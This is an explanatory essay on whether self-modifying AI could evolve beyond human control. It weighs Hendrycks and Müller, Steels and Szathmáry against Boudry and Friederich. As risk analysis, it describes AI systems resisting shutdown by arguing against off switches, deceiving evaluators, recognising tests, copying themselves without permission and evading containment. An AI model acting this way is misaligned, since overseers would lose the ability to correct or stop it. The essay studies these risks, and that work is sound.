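# Could AI systems that modify other programs evolve in uncontrolled, undirected ways?

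## Self-modifying programs and the conditions for evolution

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how programmers used this technique in the early days of computing to fit more program into scarce memory. Most modern programming languages keep a program's instructions separate from its data, which prevents accidental self-modification. Self-modification has returned in another form with AI agents, which are language models equipped with software tools and left to carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents can rewrite the code, prompts and stored notes that shape their own behaviour.

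The idea that machines could evolve as living things do, by copying, variation and selection that nobody directs, is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, recounts this episode and points out that many early predictions mistook evolution for a drive towards perfection, with machines as the obvious next stage. Modern evolutionary theory contains no such drive. It sets out a short list of conditions for evolution, and a population of programs can be checked against them.

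### Programs that work on programs

A meta-program is a program that writes, changes or selects other programs. The most ordinary example is a compiler, which translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. The same input gives the same output, so a compiler on its own produces hardly any variation for selection to act on.

Genetic programming goes further by breeding programs. It starts with a population of programs, usually bad ones, and randomly changes bits of their code or splices together pieces of two programs. It then scores each program on how well it does the user's intended job, builds the next round from the better ones, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Abramsky and colleagues describe the whole loop as running inside a sealed enclosure, so the altered code cannot affect anything outside. An AI coding agent is also a meta-program.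 Given a bug report, it reads the relevant files, writes a change meant to fix the bug, runs the tests and keeps the change if they pass.

Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). Self-replication is when a system makes a working copy of itself, and a system can have either ability without the other. An agent that revises its own prompt every night on a single machine modifies itself but does not replicate, while a computer worm can spread copies of itself across a network without changing its code. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because, although some spread more than others, they do not mutate.

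Evolution requires copies that differ, and those differences must be passed on when the copies are themselves copied. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this. His design has one part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, another that duplicates the blueprint, and a third that coordinates the two. Given a blueprint of itself, the machine builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the blueprint. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* considers what happens if the machine also has a module with some other function and random errors occur in the blueprint. An error that damages the copying machinery produces a machine that can't reproduce, but one that affects only the extra module produces a machine that still reproduces and passes a new trait to all its descendants. This is heritable variation, but a system that only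 edits itself can't evolve through it unless something also makes copies.

Abramsky and colleagues remark that software engineers avoid self-modifying code because they cannot control it, predict it or analyse it in advance. Researchers in artificial life, who try to produce lifelike processes in software and other media, want such code for the same reasons.

### Three conditions for natural selection

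Most authors take their list of conditions for evolution from the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970). *The Units of Selection* reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will change as long as all three hold.

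Lewontin's wording of the last principle needs a small correction, because the trait has to be heritable, not fitness. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why with an example in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones this year, height runs in families, and next year height makes no difference to anyone's success. The population grows taller even though parents do not pass their fitness on to their children. Lewontin's later version makes this change, and the conditions in common use are therefore variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Fitness here means how many lasting copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

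Lewontin stressed that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they do not require DNA. He reported experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare molecules met all three conditions. The researchers put RNA in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutant molecules. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ordinary RNA would multiply about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant about a millionfold. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so a variant's fitness depends on its environment.

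Nobody in this dispute denies that software can meet the conditions for evolution. Maarten Boudry, who doubts that AI is close to dangerous evolution, grants in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works in computers as well as in living things. There is less agreement about how much copying the conditions require. The AI researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, replaces heredity with "retention", which requires only that each version resemble the one before it. His example is the web browser. Chrome's features attracted users, Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. No browser had offspring, but successful designs persisted and rivals imitated them. Mark Ridley's textbook summary, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, is stricter and lists reproduction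 as a separate condition. AI development already meets Hendrycks's conditions, but whether it meets Ridley's would depend on what counts as a generation.

A worked case shows how little it takes for a variant to win. Imagine a million copies of a program, a thousand of which carry a small change. In each generation, for every 10 copies that an ordinary program leaves, a changed one leaves 11. The ratio of changed to ordinary programs then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, starting from 1 to 999:

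ratio after *t* generations = 1.1^*t* ÷ 999

The changed programs spread slowly at first, making up about 1 per cent of the population after 25 generations and about 10 per cent after 50. They become a majority at generation 73, reach 93 per cent by generation 100 and exceed 99 per cent by generation 125. The change need not make a program better at anything users care about, and one that only made it harder to delete would produce the same curve.

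The variant can also spread by copying itself sooner, without making more copies each time. Godfrey-Smith considers two types that each split into exactly two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The quick type multiplies by 2 per day and the slow type by the square root of 2, about 1.41. From equal starting numbers, the quick type makes up 97 per cent of the population after ten days. The types do not have to compete for resources. Lewontin describes two bacterial strains with different division times in more broth than either can use. Both grow without limit, but the slower one still shrinks as a share of the total.

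Once the changed programs have taken over, the process in the example stops. It restarts only if another variant appears, and if the programs can change in only a few ways, it will eventually stop for good. A process is called open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of things. The standard example is life on Earth, which went from single cells to complex cells to many-celled bodies. Genetic programming is usually not open-ended, because it stops when a program scores well enough. Lewontin's conditions guarantee change for as long as they hold, but not open-endedness. Abramsky and colleagues warn that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measurement that relies on the model.

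### Blind or intelligent, imposed or not

In biology, mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. When bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic, the few that happen to carry a protective mutation survive. No one does the selecting, either. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that the environment plays the role in natural selection that people play in artificial selection, such as dog breeding. A designed meta-program seems to be the opposite in both respects. A programmer or a language model proposes a change for a purpose, and a test that somebody chose determines whether it stays.

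Where variation comes from and where selection comes from are separate questions, so AI cannot be placed on a single scale from wild to designed. Dog breeders, for example, choose the parents but have traditionally had to wait for whatever mutations came along. Variation is blind when a change is no more likely to arise because it would be useful, and intelligent when something with an idea of the likely effects proposes it. Selection is imposed when someone sets a criterion and applies it. Otherwise it arises from the surroundings, and variants that are good at spreading become more common.

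| | Selection imposed | Selection arising from the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind variation** | Genetic programming: random edits to code, which stay if the program scores well on a user's test | Wild bacteria: random copying errors in DNA, which spread if the bacteria that carry them multiply faster |
| **Intelligent variation** | An AI agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that pass coding tests chosen by its developers | Hypothetical: an AI system that adds code to help itself spread, while nobody chooses among its copies |

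The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, belongs at the bottom left. The example at the bottom right is based on a suggestion, reported by the technology site Stuff, that a language model could predict which functions it needs to persist and copy itself, then find and incorporate the code.

Lewontin's conditions can hold in all four cells. Godfrey-Smith says that variation need not be random and that the difference between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, but he adds that natural selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is directed. By these conditions alone, AI already evolves or soon will. Boudry and Friederich's central criticism of Hendrycks is that meeting such minimal conditions does not make a process much like the evolution of lions or liver flukes. They argue that the more a process is steered by intelligent agency,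 the weaker the resemblance.

The table's columns correspond to a distinction that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make in a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but argue that regulators can do little with it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

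They have a point, because real cases don't always fit one category. Google's engineers planned Chrome's features, but its spread depended on the separate choices of millions of users, not on a test set by any single party. The rows overlap too. Genetic programming usually relies on a fixed routine to make random changes, but researchers have also made that routine modifiable. One such system, EvoMachina, contains a "Mutator" that alters other programs and a "Mutator Mutator" that alters Mutators. According to Abramsky and colleagues, nobody can generally predict what a given modification will do in such systems, yet selection can still favour the routines that tend to produce improvements. Variation then becomes less blind, even though nobody understands how.

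The table also helps distinguish undirected evolution from uncontrolled evolution. Evolution is *undirected* when neither the variation nor the selection serves anyone's goal, which is true only of the top right cell. It is *uncontrolled* when people do not decide which variants multiply, even if something else does. The hypothetical system at the bottom right is uncontrolled but not undirected, since its changes have a purpose. Imposed selection does not guarantee human control either, because something other than a person might impose it. For example, an AI system that escaped its operators might write new versions of itself, run them against a test it had devised and copy the winner. It would belong at the bottom left with the obedient coding agent, because its evolution would be directed at every step, but people would have lost control of it.

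Uncontrolled evolution can still be contained. When the biologist Thomas Ray let small self-copying programs compete in his Tierra system in the early 1990s, he did not choose which of them multiplied, but he could switch off the computer. The worry about AI is that a population of systems might move from a contained setting to one where no such switch exists. That move need not itself result from evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They call this "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it allows a move to the ecosystem scenario.

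### Passing on what a system has learned

Software also permits a kind of inheritance that biology mostly lacks. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that creatures pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so a blacksmith who builds up strong arms would have strong-armed children. *Instrumental succession* explains that biologists still call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian and contrast it with Darwinian inheritance, which excludes acquired traits. The blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained, because exercise changes his muscles but not the DNA he passes on. An AI agent, however, can save what it learns in the same files that are copied. If it works out a faster way to search a database and saves the method in its notes or code, a copy that someone makes the next day starts out with that method.

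*Instrumental succession* extends the idea to the training of language models, in which the words and phrases people use most often become embedded in the model. This analogy is looser because the people who wrote the text are not earlier versions of the model. An agent whose copies inherit its own edits is a closer parallel. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The release quotes Steels calling the potential speed "deeply alarming".

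An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970, and which Hendrycks treats as the general description of evolution, shows where the speed would come from. Price split the change in a population's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the value of an individual's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and its copies. The covariance term measures selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more copies. The other term measures how the copies differ from their parents.

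Suppose a population of programs averages 50 on some test, and the average rises to 52 when each parent is counted once for every copy it leaves. Selection has contributed two points. If blind mutation then alters the copies, the next generation will probably average 52 or less, because most random edits to a working program do harm. If each copy instead inherits a three-point improvement that its parent worked out and saved, the next generation averages 55. Three of the five points gained then come from something other than selection, which illustrates Godfrey-Smith's qualification. Copies can also inherit harmful changes this way, such as a corrupted memory file, as faithfully as they inherit a clever search method.

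Writers who apply these ideas to AI give three answers. Hendrycks, and later Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warn that AI systems will evolve outside human control unless people prevent it. Boudry and Friederich think AI evolution will more likely remain a form of breeding, in which people choose the systems they want. The third answer is that self-modifying systems will direct their own development by designing, testing and choosing their successors.

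## The case that AI systems will come to evolve outside human control

### Competition between developers

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Together, these claims suggest that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. He believes people can foresee this much without knowing how future systems will work, just as biologists formed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

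"Selfish" here describes a trait's effects and implies no feelings or intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI system might help people build more intelligent successors whose inner workings happen to be harder to interpret. The system counts as selfish because people end up with less control, even if neither they nor the system wanted that result.

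Hendrycks tells a story, which he calls speculative and far from certain, about how the conditions for selection might come to hold. Companies use AI agents for different jobs and give them different goals and limits, so the agents vary. Companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones, so successful traits persist. Companies whose agents perform well expand, while those that hold back lose business. Boudry and Friederich regard this kind of selection as breeding, because people do the choosing. But nobody in the story chooses what the whole population of agents becomes, since each manager chooses only an agent.

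The selfish traits come from differences in the limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can do and some other things besides, so its best available option is never worse:

best result from lawful and unlawful options ≥ best result from lawful options alone

The looser agent may do better than the stricter one even if it breaks the law only on the few occasions when doing so benefits it. The inequality assumes, though, that the agent judges the risks correctly and that having the extra options has no downside. A company whose customers can sue it might pay more for an agent that reliably stays within the law. Competition would then favour the stricter agent, so the premise about selfishness depends a good deal on the laws and markets in which the agents compete.

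Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken supervision. In his scenario, overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without needing to correct it. Companies give agents open-ended tasks, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Some agents persuade their overseers that having an off switch makes the agents less reliable, and others embed themselves so deeply in power grids or financial systems that people struggle to remove them. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation of AI systems, and humans no longer control how they evolve.

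He estimates that AI systems could modify their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. A thousand modifications an hour is about 8.8 million a year. Selection would probably be slower than modification, because a variant must be in use long enough to succeed or fail. That might take minutes for a trading program but a year for an agent that runs a company.

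Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution also produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that the mechanisms that support altruism among humans, such as reciprocity and kinship, might fail between humans and AI. Reciprocity, for example, tends to last only while each side has something to offer the other. He also doubts that a few careful developers could change the outcome, since others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs. He describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages rivals. Selection then has few competing designs to act on, and the researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced AI.

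### How breeding could turn into something else

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS on 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry start from biology, especially from what happens when a breeder's control is incomplete. According to the abstract in The Living Library, they think several current trends push AI towards open-ended evolution, including automated searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that deploy themselves. Much of this work is still under human control. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the paper begins with cases that resemble breeding, including techniques used in leading AI development to improve system prompts or whole models through repeated variation and selection.

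Breeding can go wrong even while people are in charge, Müller and colleagues argue, because breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their "phenotype". In biology, this means an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. For an AI system, it means what the system does in tests, which may not reveal rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 tasks on average, and its developers test it on 10,000. The chance that they see no failure at all is

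(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The evaluators would probably approve the system, which would fail about 100 times over the next 10 million tasks. Müller and colleagues say that evaluation will "inevitably" be of this kind. This claim would be too strong if researchers learned to predict a system's behaviour from its weights.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with farm animals, which thousands of years of breeding have made easier to control. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping from them. A shepherd can manage a flock partly because he can outthink the sheep, but AI developers are working to narrow the equivalent gap between themselves and their systems.

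This kind of selection can happen by accident. Developers might build 100 variants of a system, 20 of which can recognise when they are being tested, and keep the 10 with the highest benchmark scores. If the ability tends to accompany general intelligence, 6 of those 10 might have it. Its share would then have risen from 20 to 60 per cent in one round, although nobody selected for it. If the ability tended to accompany low scores, the same procedure would make it rarer. The argument therefore depends on an empirical claim about which traits go together, and some traits that accompany intelligence may be helpful, such as a better understanding of what developers want.

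Developers can also select directly for obedience, but Müller and colleagues expect a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its controllability. If they are right, developers who select for control will have somewhat less useful systems than rivals who don't, which brings back the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes.

Deception connects the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive agent gains leverage over people and can use it to acquire further abilities. One of these might be making copies that pass on their differences. This could happen whether the deception first arose through evolution or through ordinary training. Such copies would make the ecosystem scenario possible. In that scenario, according to the abstract, selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple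 systems. Part of the evidence comes from digital organisms, such as those in the Avida simulation that evolved to evade a test.

### Danger without human-level intelligence

In Quillette, Boudry quotes the claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", meaning human-level intelligence. Their example is the rabies virus, which spreads through saliva and can make infected animals aggressive and more likely to bite. The virus has no brain, but variants that happened to change their hosts' behaviour in this way spread more than those that did not.

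Rabies shows that a mindless replicator can manipulate a far more intelligent host. It is weaker evidence that such a replicator could threaten humanity, since many countries have eliminated rabies in dogs through vaccination. The example also applies only to the ecosystem scenario, in which a replicator in an open environment could do harm while remaining quite stupid. In the breeding scenario, the danger comes from systems that become clever enough to deceive their breeders.

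A simple replicator might also acquire abilities that it had not evolved. Bacteria can pick up working genes from other bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and gain in one step what took another lineage many generations to evolve. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks compares this to AI systems that could take in ready-made code. The shortcut matters most for abilities that have several parts. Suppose an ability requires three changes, each of which arises by chance in one copy in a million and is useless without the other two. All three would arise together in one copy in a million million million, but a system that finds a finished module with that ability needs only to install it. Software may even suit this kind of transfer better than DNA does, because programmers write modules for reuse and document how to connect them.

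The argument that such systems threaten humanity as a whole is about competition for resources. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release states that humans and AI systems share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Such growth is hard to notice at first and then very fast. A program that started on one computer and doubled its numbers every week would occupy about a million computers after 20 weeks, half of them added in the final week. This assumes that nobody interferes. The computers' owners would try to remove the program, and its survival would depend on whether they removed every copy.

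### Why imperfect containment selects for evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. They point to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests that do the same with pesticides.

This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical population of a million copies of a program, 10 carry a trait that makes the containment system miss them. Each round of containment removes 99.9 per cent of the other copies. After two rounds, the survivors of both types multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again.

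| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After one round | about 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| After two rounds | about 1 | 10 | about 91% |
| After regrowth | about 91,000 | about 909,000 | about 91% |

The containment system removed 99.9 per cent of all copies in its first round. If it runs again after the regrowth, it will remove only about 9 per cent, because few ordinary copies remain. It still works as well as before against those. The system did not create the resistant trait, because 10 copies already had it.

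Weaker containment would have selected for the trait more slowly. If each round removed only 90 per cent of the ordinary copies, about 10,000 would survive two rounds and the resistant share would be 0.1 per cent. This is a poor reason to prefer weak containment, which leaves far more copies at large and gives new resistant variants more chances to arise. But the difference in selection does make the number of copies removed a misleading measure of success.

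Containment is much more likely to succeed if it begins while the population is small. If one copy in 100,000 is resistant, a population of 1,000 has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no resistant copies, so two rounds would probably remove every copy. Adding a second method of containment also helps. If one copy in 100,000 evades each method, and evading one does not affect the chance of evading the other, only one copy in 10 billion evades both. Intelligent variation weakens this protection, because a single ability, such as deceiving the operators, might defeat both methods.

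Biologists face the same problem when they design genetically modified bacteria for release into the soil. They can add a "kill switch", a set of genes meant to kill the bacteria under certain conditions, but a bacterium survives if a mutation disables the switch. According to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, mutants that escape a switch controlled by a single gene will almost certainly appear in a population large enough to treat a field. Halvorsen and colleagues tested improved switches in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and still found far more escapes than field use would allow.

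Unlike present-day AI, the bacteria copy themselves. The worked example assumes that the programs can do this too, and that copies of a resistant program inherit its resistance. If people make all the copies, there are still only 10 resistant programs. The owners can replace the rest from a stored original, and the resistant share never grows. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recalls that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy once argued that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. It responds that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

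A milder version of the problem can arise while people still do the copying. Suppose developers discard every model that they catch deceiving them and build new models from the rest. This removes the traits of clumsy deceivers, but the developers keep and copy any model that deceives without detection. Hendrycks likewise argues that training objectives cannot select against all deception. Unlike a doctor treating an infection, the developers can go back to an older model, but only if they discover the problem.

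### The demand for complete control

If any gap in control selects for variants that can use it, then control must have no gaps. According to the HUN-REN release, the authors' main recommendation is that humans must keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. The abstract also proposes that regulators limit which systems can replicate, treat model variants as a kind of genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

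This standard is extremely hard to meet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them, and no central authority can be sure of finding every copy. Rival companies and governments would also have to accept a common controller. The arrangement resembles Hendrycks's optimistic story, in which one trustworthy laboratory shapes nearly all advanced AI, and it has similar weaknesses, because it requires some person or institution to hold the power and use it well.

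Complete control may also be unnecessary. In the worked example, containment fails because survivors multiply between rounds. Controls that removed copies faster than the survivors could replace them would shrink even a partly resistant population, as long as no variant escaped the controls entirely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would presumably answer that nobody can know in advance whether such a variant exists.

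Müller and colleagues defend acting early on grounds of precaution. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that when the possibilities include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. The Rio principle is much weaker than that, and it leaves open how much a measure may cost, which is the main difficulty with a proposal to control all AI reproduction. Their comparison with COVID-19 supports a more modest conclusion. They argue that scientists already knew the routes by which new animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes before the pandemic.

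Controlling reproduction also requires defining what to control. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. Assessors would examine the whole agent system rather than only the model's own abilities, because a model that cannot copy itself might still run inside software that stores its changes, launches new copies and keeps the successful ones.

### Whether AI could bring a major transition

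Szathmáry warns in the HUN-REN release that failing to act could lead to a new "major transition" in evolution, in which evolvable AI would replace or at least dominate humans. The term comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which he wrote with the biologist John Maynard Smith. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* lists the book's eight transitions, which include the joining of separate replicators into chromosomes, the change from RNA to DNA and the origin of sex. Brooks counts eight such transitions, or perhaps seven, in nearly four billion years.

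Some of these events changed how life stores and transmits information, and others produced a new kind of individual. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey draws this distinction in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). The change from RNA to DNA changed how information was stored. The origin of the complex cell produced a new kind of individual, because two microbes that had reproduced separately became parts of a cell that reproduces as a whole.

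If self-copying software evolved, it could reasonably be called a transition in how heritable information is stored, with computer memory doing the job that DNA does in organisms. The abstract of *Evolvable AI* describes a possible shift in both the "units and substrates" of evolution, which is a larger claim. A new substrate alone does not create a new kind of individual, and neither would the replacement of humans by AI. Species have displaced one another throughout the history of life, and biologists do not count each case as a major transition.

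Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers how something that a lineage produces for its own use could become part of a new individual. He thinks AI's origin as a human product and tool makes such a transition easy to overlook but does not rule it out. He points out that in both dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells that began as part of one animal's body have become lineages that pass from host to host, mutate and undergo natural selection. A subordinate part can thus become an independent population that harms the kind of organism it came from, which is roughly what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear from AI.

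According to Rainey, present AI systems have not taken this step. Developers retrain and update large language models and keep the improvements, so the models change and persist, but they do not reproduce. Rainey calls such change non-Darwinian and compares it to Lamarckian inheritance. Hendrycks would count it as evolution under his looser conditions, so the two could disagree about whether language models are evolving even if they agree about what the models currently do.

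Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could eventually make humans and AI a single unit of selection. Rainey describes two ways such a unit could come to reproduce. AI systems that already copied themselves might form lasting partnerships with humans, as separate organisms do in symbiosis. Or parents might pass their AI systems on to their children, along with what the systems had learned from the family. Selection could then act on the pair, but in the family case it would act at the pace of human generations, much more slowly than the evolution Hendrycks describes. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without forming a single mind.

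In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost much of their independence. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and works under the control of the nucleus. Rainey points out that no evolutionary principle guarantees the leading role to the lineage that starts a transition, so humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria.

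Rainey thinks businesses may already offer suitable conditions. Companies vary and compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making in a portable AI system, its owners could install the system elsewhere, recruit new staff and produce a second company much like the first. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most descendants. He expects that these companies would hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI system's routines.

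## The case that AI evolution will remain a form of breeding

Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish even while managers choose which agents to use. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that this overlooks what breeders have done to animals. Wolves and sheepdogs both evolved under Lewontin's conditions, so AI systems that meet those conditions could resemble either one.

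### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith lists several respects in which a population can be more or less Darwinian and treats each as an axis on a graph, so every evolving population has a position in a "Darwinian space". Textbook cases of natural selection are near one corner, and empires are far from it. Some empires do better than others and expand into their neighbours' territory, but they do not produce small empires that resemble them.

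AI development is far from the textbook corner in most respects:

| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Rare but steady: after repair, at most about one per 10 billion DNA letters copied | Almost none, so new variants come mainly from deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
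| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Mixed: one wrong character can break a program, but a slight change to a network's weights usually does little |
| What can pass on a change | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm | Any file that someone copies |
| Reasons for success | Mainly the organism's own traits | The system's traits, but also its price and marketing |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

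Boudry and Friederich focus on inheritance, selection and the size of changes. They also object that Hendrycks never makes clear where most of the variation would come from.

Evolution does not always become safer as it departs from textbook natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements freely, because the lineages become mixed. Yet they acknowledge that bacteria also swap genes, which has not made bacteria harmless. Their case rests instead on selection. Even if all variation were random, a breeder who rejected every aggressive animal would end up with gentler ones.

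Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which also cover deliberate breeding. He then infers that AI will become selfish because natural selection usually produces selfishness, but the evidence for this comes from organisms that nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection, which Godfrey-Smith also considers theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich rightly reply that the difference greatly affects what a population becomes, even if it does not affect whether the population evolves. But Hendrycks also argues that companies under pressure may deliberately choose the more ruthless agent, and this argument does not depend on what "natural selection" means.

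### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, specialist societies used this criterion in the second half of the nineteenth century. Most house cats choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich count cats as only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral.

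Whoever controls reproduction decides which traits spread. Most dog breeders wanted gentle, obedient animals. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed from them, so aggressive dogs leave fewer descendants. Boudry and Friederich think AI is similar. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. In a plain-language account of the paper, Boudry adds that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its developer hurries to stop the behaviour, and some customers now complain that chatbots are boring.

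A domesticated AI system can obey its owner and still be very dangerous to everyone else. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's argument about ruthless companies with the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

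The aviation example works because the customers are on the plane. A company that uses an AI agent to mislead other people might be satisfied with it, and buyers will not reward safety as reliably when somebody else suffers the harm. Regulation and liability law would have to provide the missing incentive. Boudry and Friederich say their conclusion depends on such pressures, and they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could do harm in many ways that nobody has listed.

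AI systems are also opaque, even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, so opacity does not make selection blind. But opacity can still make selection go wrong, as their own example shows. Potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again.

### What they concede

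Boudry and Friederich qualify their argument by accepting that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, many generations of selection could produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies. They illustrate this kind of selection with a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge area of jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners build more robots like themselves.

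In 2026, Boudry went further and wrote that the release of feral AI was plausibly bound to happen, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He notes as an exception that early humans wiped out many species of large animals. In his view, those humans were much more intelligent than the animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on the human side. His argument assumes that the domesticated systems would be at least roughly as capable as the feral ones, and that people would have deployed them in time.

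### Whether chess computers settle the matter

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because AI developers are selecting for intelligence. According to a figure caption reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect human control.

The caption leaves out dogs. Breeders selected many dogs for tameness and obedience, which affect how easily people can control them. AI developers could likewise select for both intelligence and obedience. It is an open question whether they can keep enough of both, and the examples of dogs and sheep don't settle it.

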